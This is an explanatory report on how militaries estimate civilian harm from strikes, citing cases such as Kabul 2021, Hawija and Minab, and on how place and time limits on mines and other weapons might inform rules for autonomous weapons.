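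In Afghanistan, according to the Joint Staff briefing, strikes by US aircraft followed US rules of engagement, while strikes by allied aircraft followed other rules. Even with a shared method, the same estimate for the same building could therefore go to different decision-makers depending on whose aircraft would carry out the strike.

This system is the closest military precedent for a graded autonomy limit. As the expected harm rises, the people closest to the attack first lose some of their choice of weapons, then the authority to decide on the attack. But every decision-maker is human, and a graded autonomy limit would add a lowest level at which software acts alone.

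### The rise and removal of the cut-off value

The cut-off value grew out of a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran the drone operation, told Defense Daily that a Predator drone had found Omar leaving a house with four people whom Gersten's team believed to be bodyguards. A military lawyer in Florida said nobody could prove this and refused to allow the strike, and Omar drove away.

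Several months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on casualty limits in advance. According to Gersten, part of the purpose was to stop lawyers and others from second-guessing commanders. The limits permitted strikes as well as restricting them. With a limit of six, a commander could proceed if four civilians were at risk.

The limit was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Under President Obama it was zero for most targets for several years, including during much of the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). Defense Daily says the government relaxed the rules at the end of 2016, but Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) had already reported looser limits that April. The limit also depended on the target. Gersten said it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden but was typically zero for a low-level commander. Two strikes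 that endangered the same number of civilians on the same street could therefore need approval from different people.

The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had been neither effective nor useful. Some critics, such as the military lawyer Adams (2017), objected mainly to the delay, arguing that a decision could take days when the people carrying out the strike had only minutes. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, said that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law required and prolonged the war, giving ISIS more time to commit atrocities. These are stronger arguments against a very low limit or a slow approval process than against any limit at all.

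When Gersten asked the head of Central Command for permission to exceed the limit, sometimes in the middle of the night, the commander always told Gersten to use personal judgement. If senior commanders approve every request, referring decisions to them may add little except delay. But Gersten's account leaves out any strikes that officers changed or abandoned because they did not want to ask for permission.

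Supporters thought the number forced commanders to consider civilians at all. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch called it a "forcing mechanism" for discussing how much harm was acceptable. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, said that without such a check, people who fight from the air are often too distant from those on the ground to understand the consequences. He also said there was strong evidence that lower limits reduced civilian harm. That is plausible, but the United States loosened its limits as the campaign turned to cities such as Ramadi and Raqqa, where more civilians would have been in danger under any rule.

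A more basic objection was that the limit was only as good as the estimates behind it. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official, said the military rarely compared its predictions with what happened. He thought a broader effort to reduce civilian harm, through training, planning and investigations, had replaced the cut-off value. But in March 2025, CERL (2025), a law and ethics centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cited press reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was moving to close the Pentagon's main programme for this work. Such a programme can improve decisions, but it does not by itself tell an officer when to ask someone more senior.

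### Estimating harm for a weapon that searches

The procedure starts with a target that someone has already identified, so it does not easily fit a weapon that will choose one later. For a single fixed target and a munition whose effects reach 50 metres, the analyst would have to check a circle of about 0.008 square kilometres. If the same munition could strike anywhere in a square two kilometres on a side, the analyst would have to check the square and a 50-metre strip around it. Together they cover about 4.4 square kilometres, more than 500 times as much ground.

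For moving targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff offer a shortcut in which the analyst can draw a circle around each civilian building near the target's possible route, instead of around the target. A strike inside any of these circles would have a high estimate of civilian harm, so the attacker waits until the target is outside them. A searching munition could carry a map of the same circles and need human approval to strike inside them. If the square held 200 widely spaced houses, the circles would cover about 40 per cent of it, ignoring the size of the houses.

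Such a map would protect people at home better than people on the move, because the US method does not count passing cars or pedestrians unless someone can predict their presence with reasonable certainty. Families fleeing a town would be outside every circle once they drove past the last house.

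## How well do the estimates match the harm that follows?

No armed force appears to have published a comparison of predicted and actual casualties for a random sample of strikes, which would be the obvious way to check the estimates. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) reports that until 2019 the Pentagon did not require commanders to assess collateral damage after a strike. The evidence therefore comes mostly from casualty files, visits to bombed sites and a few investigations.

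In a study ordered by Congress, McNerney and colleagues, of the research organisations RAND and CNA, found that the Pentagon's records were often too poor for counting the harm after a strike. They interviewed more than 80 officials, planners and aid-group staff, and analysed a random sample of the over 3,000 military documents they collected. Staff typed some strike logs by hand, and some of the people checking casualty reports could not access the classified network that held the official strike assessments.

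### The Pentagon's files and the bombed sites

*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation, provides the largest body of evidence on why predictions fail. It analysed 1,311 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of these reports credible, meaning that the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Reporters visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. In 35 of the credible cases they found the exact point of impact and people who had been there, and they checked deaths against death certificates and hospital records.

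The causes appeared different when examined on the ground. One strike could have several causes, so the shares overlap. A dash means Khan gives no figure.

| Cause | Pentagon files: share of cases | Pentagon files: share of casualties | Sites visited: share of cases | Sites visited: share of casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians mistaken for fighters | 4% | – | 17% | nearly a third |
| Civilians present but undetected | a fifth | slightly under a fifth | 37% | nearly three-quarters |
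| People entering the area after launch | more than half | 10% | – | – |
| Secondary explosions | – | nearly a third | – | half |

Part of the difference probably arises because a drone can film a man pushing a cart towards a target but not a family indoors. McNerney and colleagues found that military sources were good at detecting small incidents in the open or in vehicles and worse at detecting deaths inside buildings. They cite a study of Afghanistan in 2010. In 19 of 21 cases, ground investigators found civilian casualties that the earlier video assessment had missed.

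The military used much the same video to predict harm and to check the prediction, so people the camera missed before a strike could also go uncounted afterwards. When a strike near Mosul University in June 2016 killed five civilians and wounded four, the military reported two injuries. One of the dead had been standing at a fruit stall under a tarpaulin. In Raqqa, the US-led coalition accepted responsibility for 240 civilian casualties, while a group of organisations led by Amnesty International and Airwars estimated between 774 and 1,600.

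Khan's figures cannot show how often estimates are wrong, because the files cover only strikes that prompted a report of casualties, and the sites were not a random sample. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, an earlier study by Khan and a sociologist examined 103 airstrikes in one area of northern Iraq, whatever their outcome, and found that one in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed. That study measured harm rather than the accuracy of each estimate, since an officer may have expected a death and approved the strike anyway.

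Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for US Central Command, told Khan that mistakes happen even with the best technology, and that the enemy lived among civilians and often used them as shields. The Pentagon's inspector general judged the targeting process sound in 2021. According to Military Times (2022), RAND, in a separate study of Raqqa, accused nobody of breaking the law of war and named conditions on the ground and poor intelligence as the main causes of harm. These responses bear on who deserves blame, but they give little reason to trust an estimate of zero.

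### What the method leaves out

According to the US instruction, its method does not cover misidentified targets, weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions or unknown people passing through. Each omission matters more when a weapon strikes long after someone made the estimate.

In January 2017, planners expected no civilian casualties from a strike, planned in advance, on what they took for a headquarters of foreign fighters in East Mosul. The strike hit three civilian homes and killed 16 people, while three ISIS buildings down the street were not hit. At the sites Khan visited, this kind of error was as common in strikes planned far ahead as in hurried ones. US procedure requires a second identification just before a strike, but an autonomous weapon would only check for a match to its target profile.

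An estimate of how many civilians are present can go out of date when people are passing through. In March 2017 a strike on a mortar in Mosul killed a man with a cart, although the operators had called off two earlier attempts because civilians had appeared. If someone walks into the danger area every ten minutes on average, at random, and a missile takes 30 seconds to arrive, there is about a 5 per cent chance that a person has entered since the last look. After an hour it is almost certain that somebody has, though they may have left again, and the original observation is little guide to who is there.

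The attack on Hawija in Iraq on 2 June 2015 shows how far a secondary explosion can reach. The target was a car-bomb factory with apartment buildings around the district. American planners changed the munitions until the model predicted no civilian deaths, the only result the Dutch air force would accept before dropping the bombs. The factory's explosives then produced a shock wave visible more than 750 feet (about 230 metres) away, and as many as 70 people died. The planners had thought the nearest civilian object was a shed, but many of the dead were from displaced families who had moved into empty buildings in the industrial zone.

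If a munition's own effects reach 50 metres and a secondary explosion extends them to 230 metres, the area in danger is about 21 times as large. The planners at Hawija knew what their target contained and could have allowed for a secondary explosion. But someone who launches a munition to search for army trucks does not know whether the truck it finds will be carrying bread or artillery shells, or will be parked beside a fuel tanker.

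A malfunction can also force a decision on the spot about whether to strike again. On 13 January 2017, a faulty first strike only partly collapsed a building in East Mosul. Four adults and four children were moving in the ruins, but the crew could not see them from the drone's angle and struck again. The military later accepted that eight civilians had died. An observer with a better view could have stopped the second strike. A weapon programmed to attack until its target is destroyed would need some way to recognise survivors.

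### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a walled courtyard in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 US troops and at least 170 Afghans. American forces expected another attack and had intelligence about a white Corolla. They followed one driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid group.

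General Kenneth McKenzie said in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021) that up to six Reaper drones had watched the compound where the car first appeared, and that the team had then observed the car for about eight hours. The team waited until the car was parked and set the missile to explode inside it. Khan (2023) reports in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* that the team also expected the courtyard walls to protect pedestrians outside. The estimation method encourages precautions of this kind. The team reported two adult men at the target and believed that the area was clear of civilians.

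The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) confirmed that the strike team had misjudged both the target and the people around it. Ahmadi had spent the day driving colleagues, collecting a laptop and loading water containers. Analysts had taken the careful handling of a package as a sign of explosives, and the winding route as an attempt to avoid surveillance. The Inspector General blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information to fit an existing belief. The investigation found no violation of law and described the decision as understandable given the threat and what the team knew.

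After eight hours of surveillance, the team knew little about the place it hit. According to McKenzie's timeline, the car entered the courtyard at 4.51 p.m. and the missile struck at 4.53. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that there was evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch. Khan reports that the CIA, using a drone, also saw children moments before impact. McKenzie said that the strike was not rushed, but also that the team had no time to study the normal pattern of life. A weapon that follows a moving target has the same difficulty, because the likely harm to civilians must be estimated again for each new street.

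### Estimating who is at home in Gaza

In Gaza, Israel's army used mobile phone data to estimate how many people had left an area after evacuation orders. The New York Times described the system in October 2023, after the army had shown it to reporters. Anonymous intelligence officers told the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, for their investigation *"Lavender"* (2024), that software took a house's usual number of residents and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. If half were thought to have gone, a house with ten residents counted as five people. Israel's military replied that its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target.

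If the officers described the formula correctly, it could estimate a neighbourhood's total accurately but be badly wrong about individual houses. Suppose 100 houses normally hold ten people each and half the residents leave. The formula gives five people per house. But if the remaining 500 people gather in 20 houses, 80 houses are empty and the others hold 25 people each, five times the estimate. People do gather like this under bombardment, as Khan found in Iraq and Syria. Phone data may also miss young children and anyone whose battery is flat.

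### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit a girls' primary school in the city of Minab. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

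A preliminary US military inquiry found that the United States was responsible for the strike on the school, officials told The New York Times (2026), although President Trump had suggested that Iran could be to blame. Officers at Central Command had set the Tomahawk missile's target coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to The Jerusalem Post, the school building had once belonged to a neighbouring Iranian naval base, which American forces were attacking, and the data still labelled it as a military target.

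Other claims are less certain. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence. In a CNN report carried by KEYT, an official said the findings had reached Central Command in April but needed further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers. US lawmakers were still demanding in July that the Pentagon publish the findings, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026) says American officials knew within hours that their military had hit the school, but PressTV is the state broadcaster of Iran, a party to the war.

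It was also unclear whether AI contributed to the decision to hit the school, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*. People familiar with the role of AI in the Iran operations told The Washington Post (2026) that an intelligence error probably caused the strike. Software that relied on the same database would have repeated the mistake.

A better population table would not have helped in Minab, because analysts apply the figure for schools only to buildings they know are schools. American officers had made a similar mistake in Tabqa, Syria, in March 2017, when they bombed two supposed ISIS headquarters, each on the basis of one months-old report. Both buildings had homes nearby, and the officers had less than two minutes of video of each. That day's strikes killed at least ten civilians.

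### What became of the US reforms

In August 2022, the Pentagon announced a plan to reduce civilian harm, which it said drew on lessons from Kabul. The plan included training against cognitive bias, a system to reduce misidentification and new teams to assess civilian harm. It contained more than a hundred actions over fiscal years 2022 to 2025, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict and the Stimson Center (2024). The Pentagon also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and chose McNerney to lead it, as Federal Times' *Pentagon taps official to oversee civilian protection in war zones* reported.

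These measures addressed errors that the estimation method leaves out. But in March 2025, halfway through the plan's last fiscal year, Defense Secretary Hegseth reportedly moved to close the main programme. The strike on Minab followed about a year later. The timing alone does not show that the cuts contributed to it, although the reforms were meant to strengthen work such as checking old target files. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and called for reform. In the summer, about two dozen Democratic senators asked Hegseth what the Pentagon was doing to prevent another such strike, according to Egypt Independent.

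### Casualties in populated areas and elsewhere

The broadest figures on casualties by location come from Action on Armed Violence (2026), a British organisation that counts casualties of explosive weapons worldwide. In 2025 it recorded 49,814 people killed or injured, of whom 45,362 were civilians. Civilians made up 96 per cent of casualties in populated areas, compared with 31 per cent elsewhere. About 97 per cent of all civilian casualties occurred in populated areas.

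The difference is large, but the percentages are not precise. Action on Armed Violence counts only incidents reported in reliable English-language media and does not claim to capture them all. Humanitarian Web's *Sudan and Gaza* explains that an incident must have at least one casualty to be counted, and that reports of "several" or "numerous" victims do not qualify. The data leave out strikes that hurt nobody, so they cannot show how dangerous an average strike is.

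The figures also leave out many soldiers. The 2025 totals imply only about 4,000 casualties of any kind outside populated areas, but the war in Ukraine alone killed and wounded far more soldiers than that. Armies rarely publish their losses, while journalists can often count the dead in a market, so the true civilian share was probably lower than reported both inside and outside populated areas. The comparison is also partly circular, because an attack on a market, school or residential neighbourhood counts as an attack in a populated area. The figures mix careful strikes with careless and deliberate attacks on civilians. They support caution in towns, but they do not establish a population density at which a rule should change.

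### What a better count of people would fix

Better counts would help most where planners wrongly believe a place is empty. They might have revealed the families squatting at Hawija or corrected the software's estimate that a house in Gaza was half full. Continuous counts could also help protect people who walk into danger, if the weapon can still abort. An annual census or a map of residents would not solve either problem.

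Even an accurate head count can mislead if the people counted have been misidentified. In July 2016, American special operations forces bombed three sites in the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar and reported killing 85 ISIS fighters. Khan found that they had hit houses and killed more than 120 villagers. The military's investigation accepted that between seven and 24 civilians might have died among the fighters, and found no wrongdoing. About 200 villagers had spent every night for a month in four houses at the edge of the hamlet, as far as possible from the fighting. Because the Americans had mistaken the villagers gathering there for an enemy force, a more accurate count might only have made the target look more valuable.

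Many density rules would also have allowed the strike on Tokhar. If the hamlet covered one square kilometre, its density was about 200 people per square kilometre, which is sparse for a town. But the four houses held about 50 people each. A density rule for weapons would need to consider both the district's average density and the most crowded spot within reach of the weapon's effects at the hour of the strike.

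Counting people does not establish whether a building is still a naval base, whether a package holds explosives or what will happen when a factory burns. Limiting where certain weapons can be used can still reduce the harm from such errors, because it keeps those weapons away from people even when nobody has noticed the mistake. But a limit that only hands the decision to a human would have changed little in Kabul, Hawija or Tokhar, where humans approved the strikes. In populated places, a useful rule would also have to restrict the choice of weapon and require a recent check of the target and its surroundings.

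## What happened when earlier rules tied weapons to places?

Treaties already restrict which weapons an army may use near civilians, and commanders draw zones on maps to control where their own forces may fire. Some of these rules add restraint in a place, but armies have used others to loosen it, usually after declaring that no civilians remain. The law of war allows added restraint but prohibits any zone that strips civilians of protection, because that protection depends on what people do, not where they are. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, nothing in the rules on precautions authorizes attacks on civilians, so people who ignore an order to leave are still civilians.

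If an evacuation empties an area, a strike that would have been disproportionate may still become lawful, because the expected harm to civilians falls. But the attacker has to judge by who is still there, even if everyone was ordered to leave.

### Weapons restricted near civilians

*Incendiary Weapons*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), traces the rules on these weapons to alarm over napalm in the 1970s. In 1980 states adopted Protocol III to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It forbids using air-delivered incendiary weapons against any military objective within a "concentration of civilians". It allows incendiary weapons fired from the ground there only if the target is clearly separate from the civilians and the attacker takes all feasible precautions to limit the fire to the target.

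The protocol covers both permanent and temporary concentrations of civilians, such as inhabited towns, refugee camps, groups of nomads and columns of evacuees, and it sets no minimum population density. The restriction would therefore move with families driving out of a besieged town, so a fixed map could not show everywhere it applied.

The protocol's definition of incendiary weapons has caused more trouble than its definition of place. It covers only munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, which Human Rights Watch's *Memo to CCW Delegates* calls a loophole. An army can argue that white phosphorus shells are exempt because they are designed to make smoke. The memo lists reports of white phosphorus use in Chechnya, Iraq, Lebanon, Somalia, Gaza and Afghanistan between 1994 and 2009. Human Rights Watch (2011) also complained that incendiary weapons were still being used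 on several continents despite the protocol.

Another rule bars an attacker from treating a town as a single target when it contains several clearly separate military objectives among civilians. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I applies this rule to bombardment, and the revised mines protocol of 1996, reproduced in UNMAS's *Amended Protocol II* (1996), applies the same idea to mines. If three army trucks stand in different streets, a commander may consider attacking each truck but may not scatter mines over the whole neighbourhood as if it were a single objective. By the same logic, the area a munition searches over a town is not itself a target.

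The mines protocol also restricts booby-traps in towns and villages. An army may place them there only close to a military objective, or with protection for civilians such as sentries, warnings or fences. But this extra rule doesn't apply when ground combat is under way or imminent, although some residents will probably still be at home.

The newest and broadest commitment covers ordinary bombs, shells and rockets. In November 2022, 83 countries adopted a declaration on the use of explosive weapons in populated areas (the Government of Ireland's *Protecting Civilians in Urban Warfare* reproduces the text). They promised to help avoid civilian harm by "restricting or refraining, as appropriate" from using these weapons there when such harm may be expected. They also agreed to consider foreseeable indirect effects, such as the loss of water or power, and to assess damage afterwards where feasible.

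The declaration is not a treaty. It states that there is no general ban on explosive weapons, and the phrase "as appropriate" lets each army decide when to hold back. Some states and many campaigners had wanted stronger wording, according to Arms Control Today's *Declaration Limiting Explosive Weapons Advances*, although the main campaign coalition welcomed the text. Explosive Weapons Monitor's *Russia* reports that Russia took no active part in the negotiations and has not endorsed the declaration. Three years after the declaration, populated areas still accounted for about 97 per cent of the civilian casualties that Action on Armed Violence counted. That figure includes attacks by countries and armed groups that had not made this commitment, so it cannot show whether the armies that signed became more careful.

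### Zones that control an army's own fire

Commanders also use zones to stop their forces from hitting one another or places they want to spare. Under US joint doctrine, neither weapons nor their effects may enter a no-fire area unless the headquarters that set it up gives permission or troops have to defend themselves against an enemy inside it. A commander might draw one around a hospital on the no-strike list. Because the rule covers effects, a munition that is dangerous out to 50 metres has to strike more than 50 metres outside the boundary.

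A restrictive fire area permits some attacks and requires approval for the rest. The commander might allow guided bombs but require approval for artillery. This comes close to a graded autonomy limit, since the same target needs more approval inside the area than outside it.

A kill box is a block of ground and airspace in which aircraft may strike without further coordination with the ground commander, which speeds up attacks. In the 1991 Gulf War, American planners drew boxes about 30 miles on a side, largely over desert. Military doctrine also defines a "free-fire area", where forces may fire without coordinating with the headquarters that established it. Not everything inside either area is a target, and crews still have to identify what they attack, estimate civilian harm and follow the rules of engagement.

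The permission therefore relies on somebody making those checks. If a commander sends an autonomous weapon into a kill box, no crew will look at the target, and the kill box itself does not replace that check.

### When armies declared an area empty

In Vietnam, the United States and its South Vietnamese allies designated free-fire zones, which American commanders later renamed "specified strike zones". Troops often had to ask local officials before firing, but generally not inside these zones, where only enemy forces were assumed to be present. The zones were meant to deny the Viet Cong shelter, food and recruits, and to allow faster attacks.

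Operation Cedar Falls, in January 1967, shows the danger of assuming that a cleared area holds only enemies: returning civilians can be mistaken for fighters. American and South Vietnamese troops removed about 6,000 villagers from the Iron Triangle, a Viet Cong stronghold north of Saigon, and destroyed their homes. Bernard Rogers, an American general who took part, later described flying over the area two days after the operation ended and seeing many people on foot and on bicycles who appeared to be Viet Cong. Some probably were, but from a helicopter, a farmer returning to a field would have looked much the same. In other zones, many villagers stayed or came back because their crops and family graves were there.

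Naval exclusion zones have a better record, partly because the sea has no residents. Navies declare them to keep ships away from a battle and to make approaching warships easier to recognise. The *San Remo Manual* (1994), a restatement of the law of naval war by an international group of experts, says that the same law applies inside and outside a zone. It also says that a navy must announce the zone publicly, limit its size and duration to what is necessary, and give neutral ships safe passage where the zone would otherwise cut them off.

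In the Falklands War of 1982, Britain declared a zone extending 200 nautical miles around the islands and warned that it might attack any unauthorized ship inside. Few neutral ships had reason to go there. A British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* outside the zone, killing 323 people. The sinking is still controversial, but an enemy warship is a military objective by nature inside or outside such a zone, and Britain had separately warned that it might attack threatening ships elsewhere.

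Iraq's zone in the northern Persian Gulf, declared the same year, was meant to stop Iranian oil exports, but neutral tankers kept coming to collect the oil, and Iraq attacked them. By the end of the war in 1988, Iraq and Iran had together attacked more than 400 merchant ships. The Nuremberg tribunal had already ruled that Germany's declared zones in the Second World War did not excuse sinking neutral merchant ships without warning. However, it did not base Admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on those breaches, because Britain and the United States had fought in similar ways.

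On 13 October 2023, Israel told more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, saying this was for their safety. Hundreds of thousands stayed, including hospital patients and people who had nowhere to go or feared the journey. Leaflets later warned that anyone who remained might be considered an accomplice of a terrorist organization. The Israeli military then said it did not intend to treat people as members of an armed group merely because they had stayed.

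In March 2024 the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported, from interviews with officers and soldiers, that troops had also set up "kill zones" around their positions. According to these accounts, soldiers shot people who entered, even if unarmed, and residents often could not tell where a zone began. The military says its orders comply with international law. In December 2023, Israeli soldiers in an evacuated part of Gaza City killed three Israeli hostages who approached them shirtless and carrying a white cloth. The army's chief of staff said the shooting broke the rules of engagement. The soldiers had expected to meet only fighters and misread clear signs of surrender at close range.

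Any rule that permits autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians gives commanders a reason to declare areas empty. It protects people only if someone has recently checked the area and the permission ends when civilians return.

### How mines tested limits on place and time

Lawmakers tried for ninety years to make mines, which are simple autonomous weapons, safe for civilians by limiting where they could be and for how long.

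Rules tying weapons to places began at sea. The ICRC cites a 1907 convention meant to protect peaceful shipping. Under it, a drifting contact mine had to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lost control of it, and an anchored mine had to become harmless if it broke loose. States also agreed not to lay mines off an enemy's coast solely to intercept merchant ships, but a navy could avoid this limit by claiming another purpose.

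On land, the danger also has two parts, as *The Law of Land Mine Warfare* explains. Someone may lay mines where civilians live or will walk, and the mines may outlast their military use by decades. The 1996 protocol addresses both by allowing anti-personnel mines a long life only under guard:

| Anti-personnel mine | Where it may be used | How long it may remain active |
|---|---|---|
| Laid by hand, without the required self-destruction | Inside a marked and fenced perimeter that soldiers monitor | No fixed limit, but the army must clear it before leaving or hand the area to forces that accept the duty |
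| Laid by hand, with self-destruction | Also outside such a perimeter | At most 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most 1 in 1,000 may still work after 120 days |
| Scattered by aircraft or artillery | No perimeter required, but the army must record the area | The same failure rates |
| Fires fragments in one direction | Beside the unit that placed it, with soldiers keeping civilians out | 72 hours without a fence |

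All of these mines remain subject to the general rules on attacks. The protocol requires warning signs to be red or orange with a reflecting yellow border, at least 28 by 20 centimetres if triangular, and close enough together for a civilian to see one from any direction.

The failure rates leave a considerable risk for several months. Suppose an aircraft scatters 1,000 mines at random over one square kilometre, and a person walks straight across it, setting off any mine within half a metre. On the first day, the chance of setting one off is about 63 per cent. After 30 days, if one mine in ten still works, it is about 10 per cent. After 120 days, if only one mine still works, it is 0.1 per cent. A time limit therefore helps a family that stays away until spring far more than one that returns after five weeks to harvest.

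The United States says its own mines perform much better than the protocol requires. In 2020 the Department of Defense put the chance of a mine staying active past its set period at six in a million. *Understanding Landmines*, by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, reports that US forces laid 117,634 mines in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991. Fewer than one of these would have stayed active at the department's rate, compared with about 118 still working after 120 days at the protocol's limit.

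*Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, by the American watchdog group POGO, summarises a report by the GAO, which audits government work for Congress. The GAO reported that self-destructing mines had failed more often than expected and that troops had not always recorded or marked the mined areas. Other government studies had found failure rates of 7 per cent or more for one type. The Department of Defense objected that the auditors had confused mines with other unexploded munitions and so overstated the failures. The two sides were also partly counting different things. A mine with a flat battery is no longer active, but it still contains explosives, and a farmer who finds it cannot know that the battery is flat.

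### Why perimeters decayed

A fence keeps civilians out only while someone maintains it. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that General Leonīds Kalniņš, then commander of Latvia's armed forces, told Latvian television in 2024 that watching minefields around the clock would take many people even in peacetime. In war, soldiers have more urgent work, and poor villagers may take the fence posts and wire for their own use.

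The protocol also excuses an army from guarding and clearing a perimeter when enemy action forces it out of the area. This exception is hard to avoid, since a retreating army cannot post sentries behind enemy lines. But armies lay defensive mines where they expect an attack, so the places that most need a perimeter are also the ones they are most likely to lose. The force that takes the ground must restore the protection "to the maximum extent feasible", but it may not know where the mines are.

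People then move back into mined areas. In Syria, casualties from mines and other leftover explosives rose by more than 50 per cent in 2025, to 1,602, as civilians returned after the fall of the Assad government, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Minefields that had endangered few civilians while front-line districts were empty became deadly when civilian density rose again.

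The ICRC's *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, a 1996 study of conflicts since 1940, found that armies and insurgents had rarely followed international law when they used mines, and that mines had little or no effect on the outcome of the fighting. Blagden, a former British army engineer who had advised the UN on demining, wrote the main text, and senior officers from several countries unanimously endorsed the conclusions. The ICRC was campaigning for a ban on mines at the time, but the officers had less reason to understate the value of a weapon that their own forces used.

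### The ban and the return to mines

In September 1997, little more than a year after states revised the mines protocol, most of them abandoned its approach to anti-personnel mines and adopted a complete ban. The revised protocol did not take effect until December 1998, so most states gave up on area limits before testing its stricter perimeters and timers. The failures they had seen came from weaker rules and widespread disregard for them.

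The Mine Ban Treaty, as reproduced by the National Academies, still requires states to mark, monitor and fence mined areas, but only until they have destroyed the mines. The ban covers mines that a person's presence sets off, but not mines that a soldier fires by remote command, nor anti-vehicle mines, which remain under the 1996 protocol. Most states thus went from limiting where self-triggering anti-personnel mines could be used to banning them everywhere. A ban is also easier to check, because inspectors can look for prohibited mines in a warehouse but can't check whether a fence will be maintained ten years from now.

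The treaty had substantial results. The ICRC estimated that mines killed or wounded about 24,000 people a year before the treaty. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines recorded 6,929 casualties in 2025, the highest number in five years, according to ABC News. The true fall may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the earlier one is an estimate and the later one counts only recorded victims. ICBL-CMC reports that 94 member states had destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines by late 2025.

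Some states never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and others have now left it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Their governments pointed to the threat from Russia, which has laid mines extensively in Ukraine and never joined the treaty. The Baltic and Polish defence ministers said that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members rejected this because the treaty does not allow suspension (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Counting Lebanon and two Pacific states that joined, 162 countries are still bound by the treaty.

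The military case is disputed even within the countries that left. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawal, and Kalniņš said that mines were ineffective against mechanized infantry. In December 2024 Estonia's commander told parliament that the country could defend itself without leaving. The ICRC adds that in 1991 attackers took only hours to breach Iraq's minefields, which held nearly nine million mines. But Iraq's troops had endured weeks of bombing, and minefields work best when defenders can fire on whoever tries to clear them. Russian minefields defended in this way did much to stall Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023.

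Conditions in the withdrawing states also favour a perimeter. These states would mostly be mining their own borders, parts of which run through thinly populated forest, and their armies could map and fence the ground in peacetime. A perimeter would be weakest if they had to retreat, which is also when they would most want the mines.

The United States has replaced its limit on where it may use anti-personnel mines with a limit on how long they stay active. President Biden confined their use to the Korean Peninsula, whereas the first Trump administration had allowed self-deactivating mines anywhere, according to the Stimson Center. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth removed the geographic restriction again and let regional commanders decide where to use such mines, as Abramson reports. The Pentagon's memo allows only mines that can both destroy and deactivate themselves. The Daily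 Herald reports that the Pentagon promises case-by-case limits to reduce civilian harm, and that ordnance experts have long warned of high failure rates in such mines.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, weapons experts reported that the United States had dropped anti-tank mines over a village near Shiraz, according to FCNL. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) cites images of American anti-vehicle mines close to villages and asks when and where US forces used them. It notes that Gator, the system that delivers these mines, is designed to scatter anti-personnel mines as well. If the reports are right, even a timer that worked perfectly would not have protected villagers who drove or walked among the mines before it ran out.

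## What limits on place and time apply to autonomous weapons now?

Apart from the rules on mines, no treaty sets a maximum area or search time for an autonomous weapon. The general law on attacks binds whoever launches one, but leaves much to the commander's judgement. Tighter limits come mostly from armed forces choosing to use these weapons in a few narrow roles, and from some governments making those choices policy. At UN talks in Geneva in November 2026, states gave themselves two more years to write common rules and left open whether the rules would be binding.

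### How armed forces have used these weapons

Most autonomous weapons in service are defensive. They fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft while a crew watches and can switch them off, and they usually protect ships or bases, where few civilians go. Phalanx, a naval gun, is typical. The US Army also used a land version in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar shells aimed at its bases. Rounds that miss at sea fall into the water, but around Baghdad they would have landed on streets and houses, so the army switched the land version to explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air.

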